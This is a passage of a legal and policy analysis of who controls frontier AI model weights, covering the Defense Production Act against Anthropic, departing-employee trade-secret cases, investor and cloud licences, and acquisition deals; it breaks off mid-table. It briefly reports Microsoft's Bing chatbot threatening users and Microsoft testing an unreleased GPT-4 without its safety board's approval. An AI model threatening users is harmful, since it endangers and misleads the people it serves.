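Hegseth doesn't appear to have carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide how far the law reaches. The act mainly lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A company that complies still gets paid and isn't liable to other customers for the resulting delays. Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of $10,000 or both.

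The government's position would be strongest if it demanded the existing Claude Gov with the two bans removed. The Act applies to anyone the president finds capable of filling the order, and Anthropic was already supplying the product. The government could also argue that the president may set conditions when allocating goods, and that these might include exemption from a supplier's usage policy.

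Anthropic could reply that the Act gives an order priority but doesn't change its terms. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The two bans had been in every version of the military policy, so they look like established terms. The government would say that the phrase covers matters such as price and delivery, and doesn't let a supplier choose which defence uses to support. Both readings are plausible, and a court might well defer to the government during a conflict.

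Retraining is a harder case. If Claude refused the department's work because of its training, removing a ban from the contract wouldn't help, so the government might order a version without those refusals. It could point to the Vietnam War, when it used the Act to order the herbicide Agent Orange from chemical companies. The military set the formula, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), and the government could argue that it can likewise specify how a model behaves.

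But the Commerce rules allow a supplier to reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that a Claude trained to do what it now refuses would be a new product, though the company has made special versions for government before, which weakens the argument. It could also argue that forcing it to write training material and shape a model's answers is compelled speech. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, when the FBI used a different law to obtain an order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

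Compulsory retraining would also be risky for the department. The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government couldn't use it to stop Anthropic's engineers from resigning. Those who stayed would be training a military model against their will, and the department would have to trust the result. Michael's memorandum had described a very similar danger.

The government's case would probably be weakest if it demanded the weights of a model that the developer sells only as an online service. It could argue that the Act's definition of materials includes products and related technical information, and that a file is easier to deliver than most military supplies. However, the original 1950 Act had a separate power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. This suggests that the remaining powers don't let the government take what it needs. The Commerce rules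 also let a company reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. This exception fits the weights of most closed models, but it fits Claude Gov less well because Anthropic had supplied that model for use on the department's systems.

The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. But payment wouldn't restore control, because the developer would have to trust officials to keep their copy secret.

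The US government can also use the Defense Production Act in a milder way, to collect information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report who owned and possessed the weights and how they were protected. Under such a rule, a government can learn who has custody of a model without receiving a copy. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act for managing defence supplies, not for regulating a new technology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

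The department hardly needed the Act for the Claude Gov models already on its systems, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used them or switch them off. It needed Anthropic's cooperation for later models, and an order under the Act is least useful there. Such an order can require delivery of a model but can't ensure that unwilling staff train a good one.

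## Employees and academics who leave

Engineers who didn't want to retrain Claude for the military could have resigned. They would have had to leave the weights behind, but they would still have known how to make them. What employees may take when they leave depends on whether it is a file, a confidential method or general skill.

### Files, methods and skill

Suppose an engineer quits an AI developer and takes a copy of its model weights on a drive, a clear memory of the data mixture that improved its last model, and ten years' experience working out why training runs fail. The developer can demand the drive back and can probably stop the engineer from using the data mixture elsewhere, but it has no claim to the engineer's experience.

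AI companies usually have staff sign an agreement to keep company information confidential, return files and other company material when they leave, and transfer their rights in what they make at work. The transfer is useful for weights because copyright, which normally gives employers the rights in their staff's work, may not cover weights. California lets employees keep inventions they make in their own time without the employer's equipment or secrets, but not if the invention relates to the employer's business, so an AI engineer who trains a language model at home may still have to hand it over.

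Confidential methods are harder to police because people carry them in their heads. Trade-secret law can protect a method whether the person leaving wrote it down or memorised it, but the employer has to identify a specific secret that goes beyond what skilled people in the field already know. A company's particular process for cleaning data may qualify, for example, but not the common knowledge that clean data helps a model. Some US courts also protect knowledge of what failed, though it is hard to see how a judge could stop an engineer from avoiding a mistake they remember.

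A non-compete clause avoids this difficulty by banning the leaver from working for a rival for a fixed period. Courts in Britain and many US states enforce such clauses if they are reasonable in length and scope. Google DeepMind has reportedly used clauses lasting up to a year for some London staff. Much of what an AI researcher knows goes out of date within a year.

California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, refuses to enforce nearly all employee non-competes, wherever they were signed. Its courts also reject the related theory of inevitable disclosure, which holds that a leaver's new job can be so similar to the old one that they will inevitably use their former employer's secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that California courts see this theory as an indirect way to impose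 a non-compete. To prove misappropriation there, an employer must show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret, and possession alone isn't enough.

Employees can freely take valuable general skills from one Californian company to another. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. They had to train their own models from scratch, but within a few years they were competing with their former employer.

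### xAI's two lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that Li was one of the company's first 20 or so engineers and had access to all parts of its technology. According to the complaint, he uploaded confidential files to personal storage on 25 July and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds xAI's claims that he had recently sold about $7 million of its shares, and that he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

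On 2 September Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order against Li. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and remove xAI's files. He had to list every place where he had stored them, and he couldn't delete anything himself, since that might destroy evidence. He also couldn't work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information was gone.

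That last term had much the same effect as a non-compete while it was in force, in a state that doesn't allow them. However, Lin based it on files Li had allegedly taken, not on what he knew. It still gave xAI a lot of power, because xAI decided when to confirm the deletion. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination also limited the order. Li said the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he refused to answer many of xAI's questions. Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning but could invoke the right question by question. An owner trying to recover a file most needs to know where the copies are, but someone who has left and is under criminal investigation may be entitled not to say. Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order, but no court appears to have made final findings against Li.

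In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing to eight employees who had moved there around the same time. It alleged that Li took the source code for Grok, that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code to a personal device, and that a finance executive took data-centre plans. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted the files before starting.

Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but nothing that OpenAI did. xAI asked for six months to look for evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before suing. She dismissed an amended version in June, this time without permission to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)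 reports that she held that asking a new recruit about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden point out that because the order kept him out of the company, xAI couldn't plausibly claim that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have struggled to prove that stolen code had influenced a rival's model. Beck Reed Riden suggests that plaintiffs look for indirect evidence, as the self-driving company WeRide did in 2019. WeRide's former chief executive had founded a competitor, which demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide. An expert said nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the court granted an injunction. This reasoning is harder to apply to language models, because every leading developer's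 models improve quickly.

If the owner could inspect a rival's files, stolen weights would be easier to trace than a stolen training method, which leaves no comparable evidence. An exact copy of the weights has the same hash as the original, and a lightly fine-tuned copy would still have mostly similar numbers.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He downloaded the documents to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning.

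The documents covered Google's AI chips, the network connecting them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, prosecutors based the charges on 105 documents, which their experts said would let the engineer "skip huge parts of the design process". His lawyers argued that he had copied personal notes to help him remember his own work, as The Wire China reports, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

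This defence tried to present files as part of an engineer's skill. Engineers may remember what they learned, but thousands of pages are well beyond what they could remember. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as a conviction for espionage, but not theft, requires.

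On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried up to ten years, but Rosen (2026) reports in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* that the recommended range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. US sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, so someone who stole a frontier model's weights could face a far longer sentence. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade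 secret theft*.

Courts can sometimes restrain a departing employee's new employer. In another dispute, a federal judge in California in April 2026 barred a company that supplies data services to AI developers from using, disclosing or destroying information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring a rival's employee. The order was preliminary, so it didn't settle whether the company had broken the law (Mealey's, *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms*, 2026).

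None of these cases appears to have involved trained weights. The xAI suits were about source code, methods and business plans, Ding's was about chip systems, and the last one was about business information and data. This may be because a frontier model's weights are far larger than code or documents, and fewer staff need a copy. Companies may also not notice thefts of weights, or prefer not to publicise them.

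### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

Staff who leave together can have much more power than any of them alone, even if they take no files. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial company. Neither the investors nor the staff could vote the directors out, and the board had legal authority over the company's models and management.

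Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had removed him.

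Most of the OpenAI staff who threatened to join Microsoft could lawfully have done so because California bans non-competes. Microsoft's existing rights to OpenAI's models made the threat far more dangerous to the board. If the staff had moved to Google, they would have had to train new models without OpenAI's weights, and OpenAI could have sued over any secrets they used. At Microsoft, they could probably have kept building on the models they had already made. OpenAI would still have owned the weights, but it would have had hardly anyone left to improve them, and a rival could have used the same technology.

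The board might have accepted the company's collapse if it thought that was the safest outcome. According to the staff letter, directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". But after a mass move to Microsoft, the work would have continued under a company that OpenAI's directors couldn't supervise, so even a board willing to let OpenAI collapse had good reason to give in.

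Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and many staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board lost even though it had the legal authority to remove him. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

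### Academics who change university

A professor who moves usually wants to continue the same research and may need a fine-tuned model to do so. Universities traditionally let academics keep their books and articles but often claim software made with "significant use" of university resources. A university may therefore claim a model that a professor fine-tuned on its supercomputer.

Yockey argues in *Scholarly Portability in the Age of AI* that academics should have a presumptive right to take their AI research tools with them. Prompts and records of conversations with a model would belong to the academic, like research notes. A model that the academic fine-tuned without substantial help from the university would also belong to the academic.

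If a model depended on the university's supercomputers, specialist staff or private datasets, an academic who had played a substantial part in making it could take a copy. The university would keep a permanent, free, non-exclusive licence, which Yockey compares to the "shop right" in US patent law that lets an employer keep using an employee's invention. If the academic later wanted to sell the model, the old and new universities would have to agree on how to share the revenue, but the old one couldn't block the sale.

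When an academic leaves, the university wants work that depends on the model to continue. It may have promised results to a funder, and students may need the model to finish their theses. Unlike a microscope, the weights can be copied, so the academic can take them without disrupting anyone else's work. This makes shared rights a sensible default for most academic models.

Yockey makes exceptions for contracts with sponsors and for models that belong to someone else. For example, OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models for their exclusive use but keeps the weights on its own systems, so a professor can't take such a model elsewhere.

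Patient records, student records and other regulated data would also stay behind unless the university and any other responsible body approved a transfer. The university would have to help the academic continue in another way, such as by removing identifying details or allowing remote access. Yockey accepts that many universities couldn't afford to prepare a safe version of the data and says access to the original would be enough.

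The proposal is weakest on models trained on such data, because weights can reveal parts of that data. Yockey suggests that an academic might be free to take a model fine-tuned on clinical notes even though the notes must stay. A university should test what a model has memorised before letting the academic take a copy. Where a rule like NIH's for genomic data applies, the academic may have no right to take one at all.

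Each extra copy makes the weights harder to keep secret, and two departures could leave three institutions with the same weights. Yockey also doesn't propose a separate safety check for models that could help someone cause serious harm. This omission matters little for a model that reads medieval manuscripts, but a university should be able to refuse to copy one that designs viruses.

### Secrecy and safety warnings

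The agreements that stop staff from taking weights can also stop them from warning people about a model. Results of dangerous-capability tests, records of security failures and plans to skip a safety review may count as confidential. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the promise.

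It isn't always obvious what a company can legitimately keep secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers. He says he had removed the sensitive parts. A company has good reason to keep research plans from competitors, but one that alone decides what is sensitive can also suppress embarrassing warnings.

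The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them if they include the secret in a court filing under seal. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about a model that is dangerous but legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and how much it helps someone who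 has already left is less clear.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, expressly protects former workers. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent.

None of these laws gives people who leave a general right to take a model with them. The best argument for such a right comes from the American exception, because weights can be a trade secret and the Act doesn't limit what kind of secret a person may disclose to an official. An employee with authorised access might therefore claim immunity for giving weights to a regulator in confidence. But the Act doesn't excuse conduct that other laws prohibit, such as unauthorised access. The exception also wouldn't protect someone who kept a personal copy, gave one to a new employer or published the weights as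 a warning.

Courts are also wary of whistleblowers who take more documents than they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee copied nearly 11 gigabytes of company files while preparing to report suspected fraud against the government. A federal appeals court upheld the company's claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The judges suggested that a whistleblower might justify taking documents reasonably necessary to the case, but this employee had taken far too many.

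An employee who took weights would find it difficult to meet that test, because evaluation results, internal messages and security logs are usually better evidence of wrongdoing. The weights might matter if the employee suspected that the company would show inspectors a safer model than the one it was using. Even then, the employee could give the regulator the hash of the real file instead of a copy of the weights. Inspectors could use the hash to check whether they had received the same model.

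## Investors and cloud partners with rights to a model

When OpenAI's staff threatened to join Microsoft in November 2023, Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models under a licence it had negotiated while supplying much of the money and computing power for training. It did not own the models or have a vote on OpenAI's board.

### What investors can get besides a financial return

Owning shares in a company doesn't give an investor ownership of its model weights or the right to demand a copy. Investors with voting shares help choose the directors, who can decide whether to release a model, but investors sometimes accept shares without votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, the company's Class N shares generally carry no votes and belong mainly to "strategic business partners". A trust whose members have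 no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects most of the directors, and a company owned by the co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Amazon and Google would normally have no say in who sits on the board, although their combined stake would be about 28.4% after the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

But a company can have influence without votes. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for some months until July 2024. In March 2025 Britain's competition regulator concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but didn't control it.

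Investors can also negotiate consent rights, which require a company to get their approval before certain decisions, such as selling itself or taking on large debts. An investor can use a consent right to block a sale of the weights, but the right doesn't give the investor a copy. An exclusivity clause limits what the developer may do, for example by preventing it from licensing the model to a rival or offering it through another cloud company.

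Payment conditions can also influence a developer's decisions about a model. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that some of Amazon's and Google's funding for Anthropic depends on milestones, and that Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in its filing. These terms give Google no right to the weights, but a developer that delays a model for more safety tests may miss a revenue target and lose money it needs to train the next one.

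### Hosting a model and holding a licence to it

Cloud companies often have a developer's weights on their machines without permission to use them for their own purposes. When a developer only rents chips and runs its own software on them, the cloud company can switch off the machines but may not have a usable copy of the weights, because some chips can keep them encrypted while the model runs.

Cloud companies also run models themselves and sell access to them. Amazon does this through Bedrock, and according to its documentation, it copies a developer's model software into accounts that the developer can't enter. Microsoft's documentation for its OpenAI service says that Microsoft hosts the models and that the service doesn't connect to any service OpenAI operates. Amazon and Microsoft therefore appear to have custody of these models. The developer has to rely on its contract with them,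 as Anthropic did after it delivered Claude Gov.

A company can also sell access to a model that it doesn't host. When Microsoft added Claude to its Copilot assistant in September 2025, the model ran outside Microsoft's systems. Anthropic could have cut off that access much more easily than it could have retrieved a copy of the weights if Microsoft had held one.

A host without a broader licence might be allowed to serve Claude to customers but not to fine-tune it for its own products. Microsoft has had both hosting and licence rights for OpenAI's models. On an earnings call in 2026, Microsoft said it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to test its products and lower its costs. Microsoft was therefore building on OpenAI's technology as well as reselling it, but it is unclear from the remark whether Microsoft had changed any weights.

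### The original AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Under their contract, artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a limit on Microsoft's rights. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft could then keep using the models it had, but risked losing access to later ones. It could also lose that access if the technology reached a set level of profitability. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

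The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was supposed to keep the most powerful models under a non-profit board instead of an investor. It was a crude safeguard, because Microsoft would have kept its rights to a dangerous model that wasn't AGI. If the board had declared that a model was AGI, Microsoft could have lost a lot of money, so it would have had a strong reason to challenge the board's judgement in court. OpenAI could also use the threat of a declaration in ordinary commercial negotiations.

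In January 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was due to run through 2030. Microsoft (2025) said it could use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in its own products. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, was exclusive to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI and Microsoft signed new terms in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27% of the new corporation. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the terms, and Microsoft (2025) filed its version with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The full contract doesn't appear to be public.

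Under the new terms, Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration of AGI would no longer cut Microsoft off from new models. The summary doesn't define the guardrails or specify who decides whether they are appropriate. The phrase might let OpenAI withhold a model until Microsoft adopts a particular safeguard, or only require Microsoft to follow its own safety rules.

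Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models and systems, would expire sooner, at the end of 2030 or when an expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. This research category generally excluded weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft kept its longer-lasting rights to them.

Models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research were an exception. They counted as research, so Microsoft's rights to them would also end by 2030. Microsoft would have no right to a model that OpenAI trained in 2031 and kept for its own researchers, but could use it through 2032 if OpenAI turned it into a product. This would give OpenAI a commercial reason to keep its best models internal, where outsiders are less likely to examine them.

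Before 2030, the same exception might still give Microsoft rights to a model if OpenAI kept it for research because it was too dangerous to release. The summary doesn't make clear whether those rights would let Microsoft put the model in a product.

An independent panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its rights to research and its share of OpenAI's revenue, so this requirement protected Microsoft from a declaration made for commercial advantage. The summary doesn't identify the panel's members or the test they would apply.

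Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. These limits were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they allowed Microsoft to build a more powerful model than any OpenAI had released.

OpenAI's new contract with Microsoft lets it publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, though the companies didn't specify the criteria. OpenAI had already released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so the earlier contract can't have stopped every open release in practice. Still, the new term suggests that Microsoft's exclusivity had limited OpenAI's freedom to publish. An investor can want such a limit for commercial reasons alone, because a public release ends exclusivity.

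### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft and OpenAI soon disagreed about exclusivity. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Windows Central reported that Microsoft considered suing OpenAI and Amazon for breaching its exclusive cloud rights. When OpenAI announced the new funding and partners, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their October terms hadn't changed.

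On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract, without Microsoft suing, to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) suggests that Microsoft was officially approving what was already happening.

The announcements by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft have the same list of terms. They leave several of the October provisions unmentioned:

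| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models | Through 2030, with later models at risk after AGI | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive? | API exclusive to Azure | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Rights to research methods | Included, but not for building AGI alone | Through 2030 or until verified AGI | Not mentioned |
| Who determines AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, with an expert panel | Not mentioned |
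| Safety guardrails after AGI | Not publicly stated | "Appropriate" guardrails | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power | No separate limit reported | Yes, for some AGI work | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Foley takes this to mean that the AGI condition is gone. The heise article *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* also reports that the companies removed the AGI clause, but describes the clause as Microsoft's right to end the agreement. That description doesn't match the October summary, in which AGI reduced Microsoft's rights.

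The expert panel may still have a smaller role. A declaration it verifies can no longer end the revenue payments or an exclusive licence, but it could still end Microsoft's rights to research methods if that October term remains. The limits on computing power may also remain. An amendment normally leaves a contract's other terms in place, so silence about the guardrails doesn't show that the companies removed them. But because of that silence, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft still has to meet any safety condition to use OpenAI's later models.

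OpenAI may eventually have to disclose more. It filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). A public filing could include the Microsoft contract, though companies can black out commercially sensitive parts.

OpenAI and Microsoft also depend on each other, which gives each a way to put pressure on the other. The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports* quotes OpenAI telling investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". Microsoft, in turn, depended on OpenAI as a customer. Foley notes that OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), warns of the company's "limited ability to control or influence"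 the companies it has arrangements with.

### Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic

Much less is public about what Amazon and Google may do with Claude. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year earlier, the FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over information.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity and, in some cases, revenue-sharing rights. They also had varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to demand exclusivity. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff also warned that a cloud partner could learn sensitive technical and business information that its competitors couldn't get. They often described terms without naming the partnership, to protect confidential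 details, so the report doesn't set out each contract term on who may use Claude's weights.

Later filings give more detail about the money than about the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion and that Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

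Rijo describes financing agreements, a chip lease and an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's October filing, but no separate licence to Claude or contract for hosting it. Such terms could be in a redacted passage or in a contract that Anthropic didn't have to file. On the public evidence, though, Amazon and Google look like shareholders and hosts, and neither has announced a right like Microsoft's to use a developer's technology to pursue AGI.

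Using several clouds also makes a developer less dependent on any one provider. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would lose customers but could send many of them to Google. However, each company that runs the model on its own systems becomes another custodian of the weights. Similarly, OpenAI's freedom to use any cloud since April 2026 makes it less dependent on Microsoft but could put copies of its weights under the control of more companies.

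### What a second lawful holder means for safety

A licensee with its own copy can keep a model running if the developer fails, so hospitals and businesses that depend on the model wouldn't lose it overnight. During the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data and "everything" it needed if OpenAI disappeared. A licensee can also test the weights itself, and it has good reason to look for problems because customers will blame it if its product causes harm.

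However, a second holder may ignore the developer's caution. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to release its GPT-4-based Bing chatbot too soon, because it needed more training to avoid false or bizarre answers. Microsoft launched it that February. The chatbot soon threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

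Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In 2024 a former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version before the board reviewed them. Nobody has shown that the tests caused serious harm, but they are the clearest evidence that a licensee holding a model's weights can bypass a safety process it has agreed to.

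A licence normally lets the licensee use a model but not stop the developer from using it. Microsoft could refuse to put a dangerous OpenAI model in Copilot, but that wouldn't remove it from ChatGPT. If OpenAI withdrew the model, Microsoft might still be able to sell it. OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, but it isn't publicly clear whether Microsoft would have to follow the committee's decision.

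Some simple arithmetic shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of mistakenly judging a dangerous model safe, and their mistakes are independent. If either company can release the model alone, the chance that at least one does so is 19%:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

If both must approve the release, the chance falls to 1%:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

In practice the gap would be smaller, because the companies would probably rely on some of the same tests and make some of the same mistakes. Joint approval would also block more safe models. Still, a second holder makes a dangerous release less likely only if it has a veto, and makes it more likely if it can release the model on its own.

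A contract can keep the benefit of a backup without giving each company a separate right to deploy the model. It could require both companies to approve the model's first release and the licensee to withdraw the model whenever the developer does so for safety reasons. If the two companies sell similar products, there is a real danger that the developer will invoke safety to damage a competitor. To prevent this, the contract could let an independent reviewer see the evidence and decide within a few days whether the licensee may resume.

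## Acquisitions and deals that license the model and hire the staff

In November 2023 Microsoft offered jobs to nearly all of OpenAI's staff, who stayed once Altman returned. Four months later Microsoft hired almost everyone at another developer, Inflection AI, and paid to license its technology. Inflection remained independent and kept its model. Large companies have since made several similar deals instead of buying a developer outright.

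### Buying the shares, the assets or neither

When a buyer purchases a developer's shares, the developer keeps title to the weights, and its contracts, debts and legal duties stay in place. But the new owner chooses the directors, who can publish the model, build it into the owner's products or delete it. Some contracts have a change-of-control clause, which lets the other party end the contract if the developer changes owners. A cloud host or data supplier can use such a clause to demand better terms before the sale goes through.

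In an asset purchase, the buyer picks what it wants, such as the weights and the training code, and usually doesn't take on the seller's debts. The contract also has to require the seller to delete its own copies, or both companies will have a working model. In the US, a company generally can't transfer a non-exclusive copyright licence without the licensor's consent, so the buyer might get the weights but not the right to use the licensed training data.

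In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the start-up for permission to use its technology and offers jobs to the staff it wants. The start-up still owns the technology and keeps the original weights, its contracts and any staff who stay. If the licence includes the weights, both companies then have a copy.

Suppose a start-up trains a model on a hospital's records and promises the hospital never to use the model for insurance decisions. If an insurer buys the start-up's shares, the hospital can still hold the start-up to its promise. If the insurer buys only the weights, it has promised the hospital nothing unless it also takes over the contract. In a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up would break its promise by licensing the model for insurance decisions, but the engineers who join the insurer can train a similar model on other data, and the promise doesn't cover that new model.

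### What the deals moved

The most detailed public account of such a deal is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Besides making job offers to Inflection's staff, Microsoft got a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. It paid separately for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. It also extended Inflection's credit and agreed to lend back some of the engineers for a transition period. The published decision omits the prices, but press reports put the licence at about $620 million and the waiver at $30 million.

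Microsoft said it needed the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. A start-up that has licensed its secrets and waived its claims can't sue its former staff the way xAI sued its former engineer. The buyer therefore gets the staff's confidential knowledge as well as their general skill.

Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three US senators, list several of these deals in a letter to the American antitrust authorities. The prices below for Inflection and Windsurf come from that letter, and those for Adept, Covariant and Character.AI come from press reports.

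| Deal | Price | Licence | Who left | The remaining company and its model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
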